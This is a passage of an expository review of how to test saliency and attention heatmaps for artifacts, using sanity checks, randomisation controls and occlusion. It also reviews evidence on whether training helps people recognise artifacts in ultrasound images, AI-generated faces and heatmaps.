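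A sink can be informative to a reader who knows its cause, much as the shadow behind a gallstone is. When the apostrophe head puts its weight on the first token, the reader learns that the head has found no apostrophe. But this inference depends on the sink's value vector being short, which is not always the case. In the four models where Zhang and colleagues could remove sinks harmlessly, the sinks held 29 to 77 per cent of the image attention in the layer where they were strongest, but contributed only 3 to 16 per cent of the magnitude of that layer's output.

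Gemma-4 was the exception. Most of its layers attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, so in a long prompt they cannot attend to the sink in the text. Image patches act as sinks instead, but their value vectors have ordinary length and dominate the output of those layers. The same edit changed Gemma-4's answers without clearing its attention map. A reader who had learned from other models to dismiss these patches as empty would have been wrong to do so for Gemma-4.

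## How to test a suspicious map

The image patches in Gemma-4 looked like harmless attention sinks, but the model's answers depended on them. Recognising a pattern therefore gives the reader only a suspicion to test. The five checks below examine first the picture, then the calculation behind it and finally the model's output. Most need only the trained model and a little computing time, but the fourth requires training a new network.

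| Check | Result that suggests an artifact | What the opposite result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw on a shared scale, with signs | The pattern fades or splits into opposing values | The pattern is in the numbers |
| Change the baseline, noise or layer | The pattern moves or disappears | The pattern does not depend on that setting |
| Compare a randomised control | A network with random weights gives the same pattern | The map depends on what the network learned |
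| Retrain on shuffled labels | A network trained on meaningless labels gives the same pattern | The map depends on the link between images and labels |
| Change the region or component and measure the output | The output stays the same | The output is sensitive to that region or component |

### Redraw on a shared scale

The first check is for display effects, because they can spoil every later comparison. The reader plots all the maps with signed, unclipped values and the same colour bar.

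Kirscher's teaching notebook *When Explanations Lie: Stress-Testing Saliency Maps Before Clinical Deployment* (2026), written for an educational challenge at the medical imaging conference MICCAI, scales each heatmap separately to improve contrast and warns students not to compare colours between maps. If a bright patch was only a hundredth as strong as a patch in the next image before scaling, the scaling is enough to explain why it looks bright.

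A programming mistake is also worth ruling out at this stage. Kirscher wrote a version of Integrated Gradients from scratch and compared its map of one X-ray with the map from Captum, a standard software library. The correlation between the two maps was 0.9998. Agreement this close makes a coding error unlikely, but both programs would share any weakness of the method itself.

### Change the baseline, noise or layer

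Next, the reader redraws the map with a different setting, much as ECG gating changes how a scanner images the aorta. Changing one setting at a time is best because it shows which one altered the pattern.

A blank region in an Integrated Gradients map is a reason to recompute the map with a different baseline, such as black instead of grey. Pixel values in Kirscher's images run from −1 to 1, so a black baseline is −1 everywhere.

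To test for speckle, the reader adds a little noise to the image and computes the map again. Kirscher did this eight times for a gradient map and five times for Integrated Gradients. The new maps correlated with the originals at an average of 0.74 for the gradient map and 0.86 for Integrated Gradients, and the prediction never changed. There is no agreed cut-off between a stable map and an unstable one. The correlation also covers the whole map, while a reader usually wants to know about one patch, so comparing that patch across the maps is more useful.

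The choice of layer affects the maps that Grad-CAM and its relatives produce. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) tested one relative, LayerCAM, at two layers of the classifier VGG16. The maps matched the objects in the photographs about equally well (0.576 and 0.580 on a scale from 0 to 1), but those from the earlier layer scored twice as high on a measure of sensitivity to small changes in the input.

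If a pattern disappears under an equally reasonable setting, it can't support a general claim about the model, although it may still support a narrower one about a single baseline or layer. A pattern can also persist across settings and still be an artifact. For example, the outline in a guided backpropagation map would remain after adding a little noise, because it comes from the photograph.

### Compare a randomised control

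Redrawing the map with an untrained network can reveal that such an outline is an artifact. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They kept the image and the architecture, replaced the learned weights with random ones and drew the map again. If the map stays the same, it cannot be evidence of anything the network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports an experiment that randomised the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the output down to the first layers. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, did not, however many layers were randomised. Some saliency maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using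 a model.

In Integrated Gradients maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several randomisation steps. The absolute values of the original and randomised maps stayed similar, but the correlation between their signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The difference arises because Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input. The table below shows four pixels of a linear model with a baseline of zero, where each attribution is the pixel value times the gradient.

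| Pixel value | Gradient, trained | Map, trained | Gradient, random | Map, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −4 |

The gradients differ at three of the four pixels, yet the two maps are identical once the software takes absolute values. Before that step, the maps have opposite signs at the strongest pixel. Anyone who runs this test on a method that multiplies by the input should therefore compare signed values.

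### The dead salmon

A randomised control also shows how easily an analysis can find a result in a system that contains nothing relevant. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated the same problem with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. They showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions (Stanford Law School, *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, 2009). A standard analysis found active regions in the salmon's brain.

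The cause was the number of tests. A typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels, and the software tests each one for activity. If each test gives a false alarm once in a thousand times, about 130 voxels will appear active in pure noise. According to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, a second analysis that guarded against such false alarms found no active regions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a counterpart in a neural network. The researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. They averaged the internal vectors of each sentence, broke the averages into components and tested whether each component in each layer correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations passed the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05, and a simple classifier trained on the vectors could predict sentiment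 with some success.

The researchers deliberately did not correct the correlations for the number of tests, and they expect that doing so would remove them, as it did with the salmon findings. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss because the vectors do contain information about sentiment. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a sentence's average vector depends on whether it contains "awful" or "wonderful". This success therefore doesn't show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

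To avoid that mistake, the researchers compared the trained BERT with 100 random copies instead of with guessing. The trained network beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish it from the random copies in any layer. When they repeated the test with parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers of the trained network did better than the random copies.

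The test uses a simple formula. If B is the number of random copies and k is how many of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. The same formula works for heatmaps if the reader decides what to measure before looking. Suppose 70 per cent of a map's colour falls on the lungs, and someone takes this as a sign that the model has learned to use lung tissue. If the maps from three of 20 random copies also have at least 70 per cent of their colour there, p is 4/21, or 0.19, and the shape of the image and the architecture could easily explain the result.

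### How much a map should change

A randomised control works well when a map doesn't change at all. Researchers disagree about what to conclude from smaller or larger changes.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the result of comparing maps from a trained and a random network depends on the images. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, each picture contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, while a trained network may respond to it because it is the evidence for the classification. The two maps can then look alike even if the saliency method is sound.

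They therefore built tasks in which only part of the picture matters. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from a particular list. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both photographs. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both showed this difference, so both methods passed.

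That result does not make guided backpropagation safe to rely on. Nie and colleagues found that a map can depend on the weights and still barely change with the class. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the size of the change as a score. A common way to compare two maps is structural similarity, which multiplies a term for their average brightness by

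(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of matching patches from the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average and the result is close to zero. A method that produced random noise would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their success.

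Binder and colleagues also show that a network keeps some of its behaviour when its upper layers are random. Suppose one input to a unit is ten times as active as another. With random weights drawn from a normal distribution, the weaker input makes the larger contribution only about 6 per cent of the time. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers therefore tend to remain important, while those that barely activate them, such as the surface of a lake in one of the test photographs, remain unimportant.

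Skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of the classifier ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 class scores still correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore have changed little.

They then ranked methods by blurring the most highlighted regions of 1,000 photographs and measuring the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards in proportion to each unit's contribution, both did better than gradients and Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation had ranked below those two under randomisation. The blurring results are open to doubt, because several members of the team had helped to invent LRP and because insensitive methods can do well on tests that cover parts of the image. But the argument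 about noise is mathematical and does not depend on them. The team recommends using randomisation as a yes-or-no test of whether the map changes, and not treating a bigger change as better.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a crop-disease study, shows how to read a partial change in a map. Saini and Manikandan trained the classifier MobileNetV2 to recognise healthy and diseased leaves, then randomised its layers from the output downwards. The table gives the rank correlation between the original map and the map at each stage.

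| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classification layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the four blocks before that | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the test because much of its map reflects the structure of the image. They also found that the brightest SmoothGrad pixel fell on diseased tissue in 62 per cent of images, compared with about 16 per cent by chance. The partial failure weakens this as evidence that the model uses the disease, because diseased spots stand out in colour and texture, and a method that mostly traced the photograph would find them too.

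The failure is only partial. The correlation fell to 0.32 once the earlier blocks were randomised, so the map does depend on those weights. The software also took absolute values, which can hide a change, and all 40 images came from the four apple classes.

Similar maps do not prove that two networks made similar calculations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares both the final maps and the routes by which a method passes the score back through a network. The routes differed between trained and randomised networks even where the maps looked alike. If a map looks the same after randomisation, it is safe to conclude only that the map cannot show what the network learned.

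### Retrain on shuffled labels

Replacing a network's weights with random values removes everything it has learned, including general features such as edges and textures. Shuffling the labels is a narrower control because a network trained on them still learns from the same images. Adebayo and colleagues randomly reassigned the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. It did no better than guessing on new images because the shuffled labels had no real connection to what the images showed. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

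"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" illustrates the logic with CT scans. If an explanation did not change after diagnoses were randomly assigned to the scans, it could not have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was trained on randomly shuffled labels. In a map of a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The Integrated Gradients map changed mainly in sign, and the digit's shape stayed clear. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

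The comparison works only if the second network memorises the labels. Kirscher's notebook includes a quick version with 512 X-rays and two possible labels, but after five passes through the data the network correctly labelled only 54 per cent of its own training images. Its gradient map had a correlation of 0.03 with the original, almost the same as the 0.04 for a network with random weights, so the quick version adds little to the previous check. Kirscher acknowledges that it is not a full memorisation experiment.

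This check needs the training data and enough computing power to retrain the network. A hospital that buys finished software usually has neither, so it will have to go straight to the last check.

### Change the region and measure the output

The earlier checks test the map. To find out whether the model's output depends on a highlighted region, the reader has to change that region and record the new output.

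A planted shortcut is a good way to practise because the right answer is known. Kirscher used children's chest X-rays, 64 pixels wide, labelled "normal" or "pneumonia", and added a bright square, eight pixels wide, to the top left corner of every pneumonia image and the bottom right corner of every normal one. A network trained on these images scored 1.000 on marked test images and 0.671 on clean ones. A network trained without markers scored 0.875 on the same clean images. About five in eight of the clean images show pneumonia, so always answering "pneumonia" would have scored about 0.625.

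The first step is to establish the gap in accuracy. Without it, nobody would know that the network had learned the shortcut, and a map that did not highlight the marker might have been correct.

Kirscher then made five maps for one marked pneumonia image. The marker covers 64 of the 4,096 pixels, so its share of an evenly spread map would be 0.016.

| Method | Share of map inside the marker | Compared with an even map |
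|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 1.3 times |
| Gradient | 0.26 | 17 times |
| SmoothGrad | 0.27 | 17 times |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 36 times |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 64 times |

When Kirscher painted over both marker corners in grey, the network's predicted probability of pneumonia fell from 1.00 to 0.40. The network was using the marker, but the Grad-CAM map showed almost no sign of it. Grad-CAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, so a method can depend on the learned weights and still miss the feature that matters most. The map figures come from one image and one training run, so they do not show how the methods would rank on other models.

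Kirscher attributes Grad-CAM's failure to its coarse grid. The design of the shortcut may also have contributed. A bright square means "pneumonia" in one corner and "normal" in the other, so the gradient for a feature map that detects bright squares could be positive in the top left and negative in the bottom right. Grad-CAM averages the gradient across each feature map to get a single weight, so the positive and negative values could cancel out. If so, a finer grid would not have solved the problem.

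The network may have used evidence from the lungs even though occlusion got a perfect score. With the marker in place, the network gave "normal" a probability of about one in a trillion. Covering a patch of lung could have made "normal" a hundred times more likely, and the probability of pneumonia would still have rounded to 1.00. Kirscher's occlusion map measures changes in the probability of pneumonia, so it could hardly show anything except the marker. A reader who wants to see weaker evidence should measure the score before the software converts it into a probability.

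What replaces the covered region also matters. Every image in this network's training data had a marker, so some of the fall to 0.40 may have occurred because an X-ray without one was unfamiliar. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to treat a feature as absent. One replaces it with a reference value, such as grey, and the other with values that are likely given the rest of the input. The two give the same result only if features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. It is safer to try several replacements and to cover regions of the same size elsewhere for comparison. Someone could also move the marker to the bottom right. If the network relies on the marker's position, its answer should change to "normal".

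If the output falls, the prediction for this image is sensitive to the region. Showing that the model generally relies on the shortcut requires results from many images, so Kirscher treats the accuracy gap as better evidence than any single dramatic example.

### Deletion scores

Researchers often turn this check into a score for the whole map. They delete pixels in order, starting with the most highlighted, and plot the model's output as they go. The area under that curve is the deletion score. A low score means the output fell quickly, which people usually take as a sign of a faithful map.

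In Kirscher's example, occlusion had the best deletion score, 0.30, but it had an advantage because its map already records what happens when grey squares cover the image. Grad-CAM came second with 0.78, ahead of Integrated Gradients with 0.86, even though Integrated Gradients put far more of its map on the marker. A better deletion score therefore did not mean that a method located the known shortcut better.

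A deletion score supports a map only if the map scores better than a random one. Zimmermann and Loho included a random map in their comparison on VGG16. On selectivity, a related measure where lower is better, the random map scored 3.57, while Occlusion scored 5.21 and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 5.96. The random map also beat both on a test that changes pixels one after another. One likely reason is that deleting scattered pixels damages fine detail all over the image, which can disturb a network more than losing one compact region.

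Insertion reverses this procedure. It starts with a blurred image and restores the most highlighted pixels first, so a higher score is better. The two tests can favour different methods. For their leaf classifier, Saini and Manikandan found that SmoothGrad had the better deletion score (0.29 against 0.39), while Grad-CAM had the better insertion score (0.78 against 0.76). They did not test a random map, and they used the scores only to compare methods on the same model, since some models are more sensitive to altered images than others.

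### Change a component inside the network

Covering part of the image shows which inputs matter, but a claim about the network's mechanism needs evidence from inside it. The researcher switches off an attention head or a group of units, or sets its activations to chosen values, and measures the model's output. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of check when they removed attention sinks from vision-language models.

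If intervening on a component changes the output, the component matters, at least under that intervention. If the output doesn't change, the conclusion is less certain, because another component may have taken over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting only A to 0 doesn't change the output, because B still copies X.

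| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off A | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off B | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off both | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching off one unit at a time would suggest that neither is used. Switching off both shows that the output needs at least one of them, and setting A to 1 when the input is 0 shows that A can control the output by itself. Real networks also contain backup routes, and nobody knows in advance which combination of changes will reveal them, so several explanations may fit the same results equally well.

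Methods that intervene directly on a network's components can also produce false findings. The same paper cites studies in which researchers used such methods to search random networks for a mechanism and found plausible ones. Anyone who claims to have found a mechanism this way should run the same search on randomised copies of the network and report the results.

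## Whether training improves readers: evidence from radiology and heatmap studies

Training could teach readers that artifacts exist, help them recognise a particular artifact, or change the conclusion they draw from a picture. Reasonable evidence suggests that training helps people recognise artifacts, although the best of it comes from studies of AI-generated faces rather than scans or heatmaps. General knowledge about artifacts seems to help less. There is very little evidence on whether training changes the conclusions people draw from heatmaps.

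### Ultrasound practitioners

Working radiology staff often know that a pattern is an artifact without knowing which one. Alsaedi, Krsoom and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation Study of Ultrasound Practitioners’ Awareness about Artefacts of Hepatobiliary Imaging*, sent an online questionnaire to ultrasound practitioners at government hospitals in Medina, Saudi Arabia. The 94 respondents, 22 radiologists and 72 radiologic technologists, decided whether each of six liver and gallbladder images showed an artifact or disease, and gave a final diagnosis.

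| Artifact | Called it an artifact | Gave the correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic shadowing | 85% | 68% |
| Ring-down | 73% | 19% |
| Acoustic enhancement (brightness behind fluid) | 71% | 53% |
| Side lobe | 69% | 19% |
| Reverberation | 54% | 18% |
| Mirror image | 53% | 40% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the middle column, so the group did no better than chance on mirror images and reverberation. Most people knew that the ring-down streak was not disease, but fewer than one in five could identify it, which they would need to do to use it as a sign of gas.

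The survey used only one image per artifact, so a single difficult picture could explain a low score. All six results concern artifacts, and someone who called every image an artifact would have scored 100 per cent in the middle column. The survey therefore can't show how often these practitioners would dismiss real disease.

It also provides little evidence about training. People with more than three years of experience were better at recognising the mirror image (a correlation of 0.33) but had no clear advantage on reverberation. Alsaedi and colleagues report significant differences between radiologists and technologists for all six artifacts, but their calculation does not compare the two professions. The averages in their table show that they subtracted each person's answer (0 or 1) from the code for their job (1 or 2).

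### Courses in reading scans

Breitkreutz, Dutiné and colleagues (2013), in *Thorax, Trachea, and Lung Ultrasonography in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, tested a one-day course in lung ultrasound, which depends heavily on artifacts. They describe 54 trainees, although their abstract gives 39. The trainees were medical students, anaesthetists and trauma surgeons, who spent two and a half hours each on lectures and cases and on practical exercises. In one exercise they scanned rubber balloons set in gel, including one filled with air that produced the reverberation typical of a collapsed lung.

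Average scores on a written test rose from 56 to 82 per cent, and scores for recognising findings in ten-second video clips rose from 54 to 78 per cent. Students with little or no ultrasound experience gained about as much as surgeons who had already taken another ultrasound course.

Some of this improvement may not be due to the teaching. There was no comparison group, and the second test seems to have used the same questions and clips in a different order, so trainees may have remembered some of them. Trainees also took the second test on the day of the course, and Breitkreutz and colleagues note that skills from a similar course faded when people did not practise. The scores don't measure artifact recognition separately from other skills, such as detecting fluid, which trainees did best.

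Larger reviews do not fill the gap. Wade, Velan and colleagues (2024), in *What works in radiology education for medical students*, combined 40 studies with 6,242 students. Most of the courses did better than the teaching they were compared with, but no method was significantly better than another overall. Results varied enormously between studies, half the studies were at serious risk of bias, and small studies with disappointing results seemed to be missing from the literature. Only four studies tested students again after a delay. The review also excluded teaching about the physics of imaging, which is where a course would normally explain artifacts.

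In one study, students who had taken an online course were less likely to recognise normal images than abnormal ones. Another found that showing normal and diseased images together could narrow this gap. A third varied the proportion of normal images in the practice set and found a trade-off between catching disease and avoiding false alarms. A course that shows mostly artifacts could similarly lead readers to dismiss real findings.

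A PubMed search found no controlled trial of teaching readers to recognise artifacts. *Evaluating the effectiveness of intensive versus non‐intensive image interpretation education for radiographers* (Neep, Steffens and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial with 48 radiographers, but the trial compared two timetables for teaching image interpretation in general. *Neonatal chest image quality addressed through training to enhance radiographer awareness* measures artifacts, but the training was meant to help radiographers avoid them when X-raying newborns. Artifacts lay over the chest in 56.4 per cent of images before the training and 55.8 per cent after it, though the figure for heart-monitor wires fell from 61.9 to 41.8 per cent.

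### Artifacts in AI-generated faces

In the closest trials of a visual catalogue, researchers taught people to look for characteristic errors in AI-generated faces, such as mismatched earrings or hair that merges with the skin.

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 real photographs and 500 pictures from five generators to catalogue types of error and how often each occurs in each generator's pictures. For example, earrings failed to match in more than half of the StyleGAN2 pictures that included them, but in none of the GPT-5 ones.

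They then trained 524 people online and tested each person on pictures from one generator. Some took a general course, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions covering all five generators. Others took a shorter course about the generator they would be tested on, with a video of one to three minutes and five practice questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when people judged one picture at a time.

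| Generator | General course: before | General course: after | Specific course: before | Specific course: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5 | 67.6 | 58.0 | 68.4 |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 65.1 | 79.2 |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8 | 77.3 | 70.0 | 83.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0 | 81.2 | 89.4 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5 | 75.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 93.9 |

The specific course worked better for the two newest generators, even though it was shorter. The general course made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion pictures because they began to call real photographs fake. Accuracy on real photographs also fell after the general course in the StyleGAN3 and GPT-5 groups, but it did not fall significantly in any group that took a specific course. A likely reason is that the general course taught people to look for errors that their group's generator rarely made, and they then thought they saw such errors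 in real photographs.

This result is encouraging for heatmaps because their readers usually know, or can find out, which method produced them. Readers can then look for that method's artifacts and ignore the rest. People who see a photograph online rarely know which generator might have made it.

Training helped most with errors that people were unlikely to find by themselves. StyleGAN3 often gives skin a texture of tiny ovals or diamonds that people can see only when they enlarge the picture. When people saw a real and a StyleGAN3 face side by side, the specific course raised their accuracy from 66.5 to 89.2 per cent.

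Five months later, 342 of the participants took the test again without reviewing the training material. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any generator or course, and results on new pictures were similar. However, about a third of the original participants did not return, and those who did may have been more interested.

Guo and colleagues had no untrained group, so practice at the task could explain part of the improvement. Practice can't easily explain the advantage of the specific course, because people who took the general course answered twice as many practice questions.

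Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, did include an untrained group. They randomly assigned 1,200 people to that group or to one of five short lessons:

- a written description of common errors
- the same description with example pictures
- a game about finding errors
- repeated guesses with feedback
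- an explanation of how image generators work

The lessons improved people's ability to recognise generated images by up to 13 percentage points without making them more doubtful of real ones. Because assignment was random, this is the strongest evidence that such training works.

Smaller gains are also common. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people five minutes of training on StyleGAN3 faces. The training pointed out the errors in six faces and included a round of practice with feedback. Trained people with ordinary face-recognition skills detected 51 per cent of the generated faces, compared with 31 per cent for an untrained group.

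That improvement only brought them up to chance. The untrained group did worse than chance because they tended to find generated faces more convincing than real ones. In another measure, participants chose the fake from a pair of faces, so a general tendency to answer "real" or "fake" could not affect the scores. Ordinary participants scored 42 per cent on this task without training and 48 per cent with it, while people with exceptional face-recognition skills scored 54 and 64 per cent. Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained groups separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

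Gray and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bray and colleagues, who gave one group examples of generated faces, another advice about typical errors, and a third the advice with reminders. Each group was correct about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for an untrained group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the training may help a little or not at all.

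### Whether training makes people too suspicious

Readers trained to recognise artifacts may start to see them where there are none. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, training raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* and describe how they tried to avoid the problem. They trained 32 US intelligence analysts with a 30-minute presentation of 50 generated images and seven real ones. The real images had ordinary flaws, such as compression and poor focus, to teach the analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is generated.

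Each analyst judged 40 images before the presentation and 40 afterwards. One group saw set A first, and the other saw set B first. Kamali and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 9 percentage points overall and by 14.2 points on real images, and conclude that the improvement came mainly from the real images.

The calculation does not support this conclusion. It subtracts one group's improvement from the other's, but both groups took the training, so its effect cancels out. The remainder mostly reflects the difference in difficulty between the two sets. The reported coefficients also allow a comparison of the same set before and after training. The table gives the approximate percentages.

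| Images | Set A: before | Set A: after | Set B: before | Set B: after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | 78 | 68 | 73 | 5.5 |
| Real | 67 | 71 | 61 | 63 | 3 |
| Generated | 78 | 87 | 77 | 84 | 8 |

Accuracy therefore rose by about 5.5 points, mainly because the analysts caught more generated images. In a separate analysis that averages the two groups and avoids the error, Kamali and colleagues found that the analysts became better at telling the two kinds of image apart, without a significant shift towards calling everything generated. The presentation therefore does not seem to have made them unduly suspicious. Practice may explain some of the gain, since every analyst took the training, leaving no untrained group for comparison.

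Including real images with harmless flaws may have helped, but the experiment can't show this because nobody saw a version without them.

### Practice with heatmaps

In the face trials, spotting an error completes the task because the error shows that the picture is fake, but recognising an artifact in a heatmap only removes a bad reason for believing something about the model. The reader still has to work out what the model does, which can be difficult even when the heatmap is perfect.

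Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes. Each curve varied randomly over 200 points, except that the researchers added a peak for class A or a valley for class B in one 30-point stretch. The AI always classified curves by this peak or valley, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation should highlight.

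A heatmap marked the important stretch of the curve but did not show whether it contained a peak or a valley. To make the heatmap less accurate, Baer and colleagues slid the marked stretch sideways until it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the true one. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one quality. In a type of test called forward simulation, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 practice curves, learning the correct answer after each one, and then for 20 more without feedback.

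| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy in the test | Named the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Chance accuracy was .500, so heatmaps that were 70 per cent correct were almost useless to most people. Making them less correct than that had little effect. It is unclear from the experiment whether the drop from 100 to 85 per cent mattered, because the results were compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

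Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many others scored near chance. With heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 right.

Participants who predicted the AI's output well did not always describe its rule correctly. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 said that the AI used peaks and valleys, nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues point out that some may have understood the rule without being able to articulate it. Even so, a person can use a heatmap to predict a model's output and still describe its mechanism incorrectly. Another 23 people, spread across all four groups, described only the highlighted area and did not mention the curve beneath it.

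People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group with the worst heatmaps, 37 per cent still agreed, although their predictions were close to guessing. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect, and mostly hardly at all when they weren't. Similarly, about 90 per cent of participants in Guo and colleagues' study of faces thought the training had helped them, including many whose course had hardly improved the average score.

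Baer and colleagues gave everyone the same 20 practice trials, so they did not test the effect of training itself. They also had no group that worked without a heatmap. With perfect heatmaps, average accuracy rose clearly above chance by the seventh practice trial, while the other groups showed no clear learning. Feedback therefore did not help people overcome inaccurate heatmaps, at least over 20 trials.

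An artifact catalogue would not have helped the readers either, because Baer and colleagues kept the colours and smoothness the same in all four groups, so a misplaced highlight looked just like a correct one. Only a check, such as altering the highlighted stretch and seeing whether the AI's answer changed, could have revealed the error.

Studies with real image classifiers have also found limited benefits. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that saliency maps helped people notice some of the features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) lists similarly mixed results. In one experiment, saliency maps helped people detect that a model relied on a misleading feature, but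 only under some conditions. In another, the maps sometimes made people worse at predicting the model's answers.

### Reading too much into a correct explanation

People can misinterpret even an accurate explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and one about something it left open.

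One explanation was a chart of how important each medical measurement was to the model overall. The text beside the chart described the importance as "overall", and the chart could not show how much a measurement affected the prediction for a particular patient. Sixty-eight per cent of participants understood what the chart showed, but far fewer recognised what it did not show. Across the four kinds of explanation, the best result for recognising missing information was 39 per cent.

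People most often over-interpreted the explanations they found easiest to understand. Participants who better understood what the explanations showed were not significantly better at recognising what the explanations left out. Those who read too much into the importance chart were also more confident than those who recognised its limits. People who are taught to read a saliency map may therefore need separate teaching on which claims it can't support.

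The evidence is indirect because Xuan and colleagues used charts of simple models, not heatmaps, and almost 80 per cent of their participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. Still, going from "this measurement matters overall" to "it decided this patient's result" resembles going from "the output is sensitive to these pixels" to "the model detects nodules", because both steps add a claim that the picture does not contain.

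Greater knowledge of AI may not prevent this. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) reports that human resources managers with high AI literacy were more likely to feel that explanations helped them, but their objective understanding was lower. The paper suggests overconfidence as a reason. This association does not show that teaching people about AI makes them worse at interpreting explanations.

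Xuan and colleagues mention an experiment by Eiband and colleagues on how trust is affected by placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. According to Baer and colleagues, related studies disagree. In some, incorrect explanations still increased people's trust in an AI system, while in others, nonsensical explanations reduced it. An explanation may also increase someone's trust in a system without improving their understanding of how it works.

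Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at decisions. In *Fool Me Once?*, they asked 85 healthcare practitioners to interpret chest X-rays with advice from an AI, which explained its advice with text, a saliency map or both. Text alone led people to rely too heavily on the AI, and adding a saliency map reduced the problem. How an AI explains its advice can therefore change what clinicians decide, but the researchers did not vary the clinicians' training.

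Two non-exhaustive literature searches found no experiment that taught people the limits of saliency maps and then measured what they concluded. The main evidence for training people to read heatmaps therefore comes from the face trials. Those trials show that people can learn to recognise visual errors, but not that trained readers would make fewer false claims about how a model works.

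## How to build a reader course and score it

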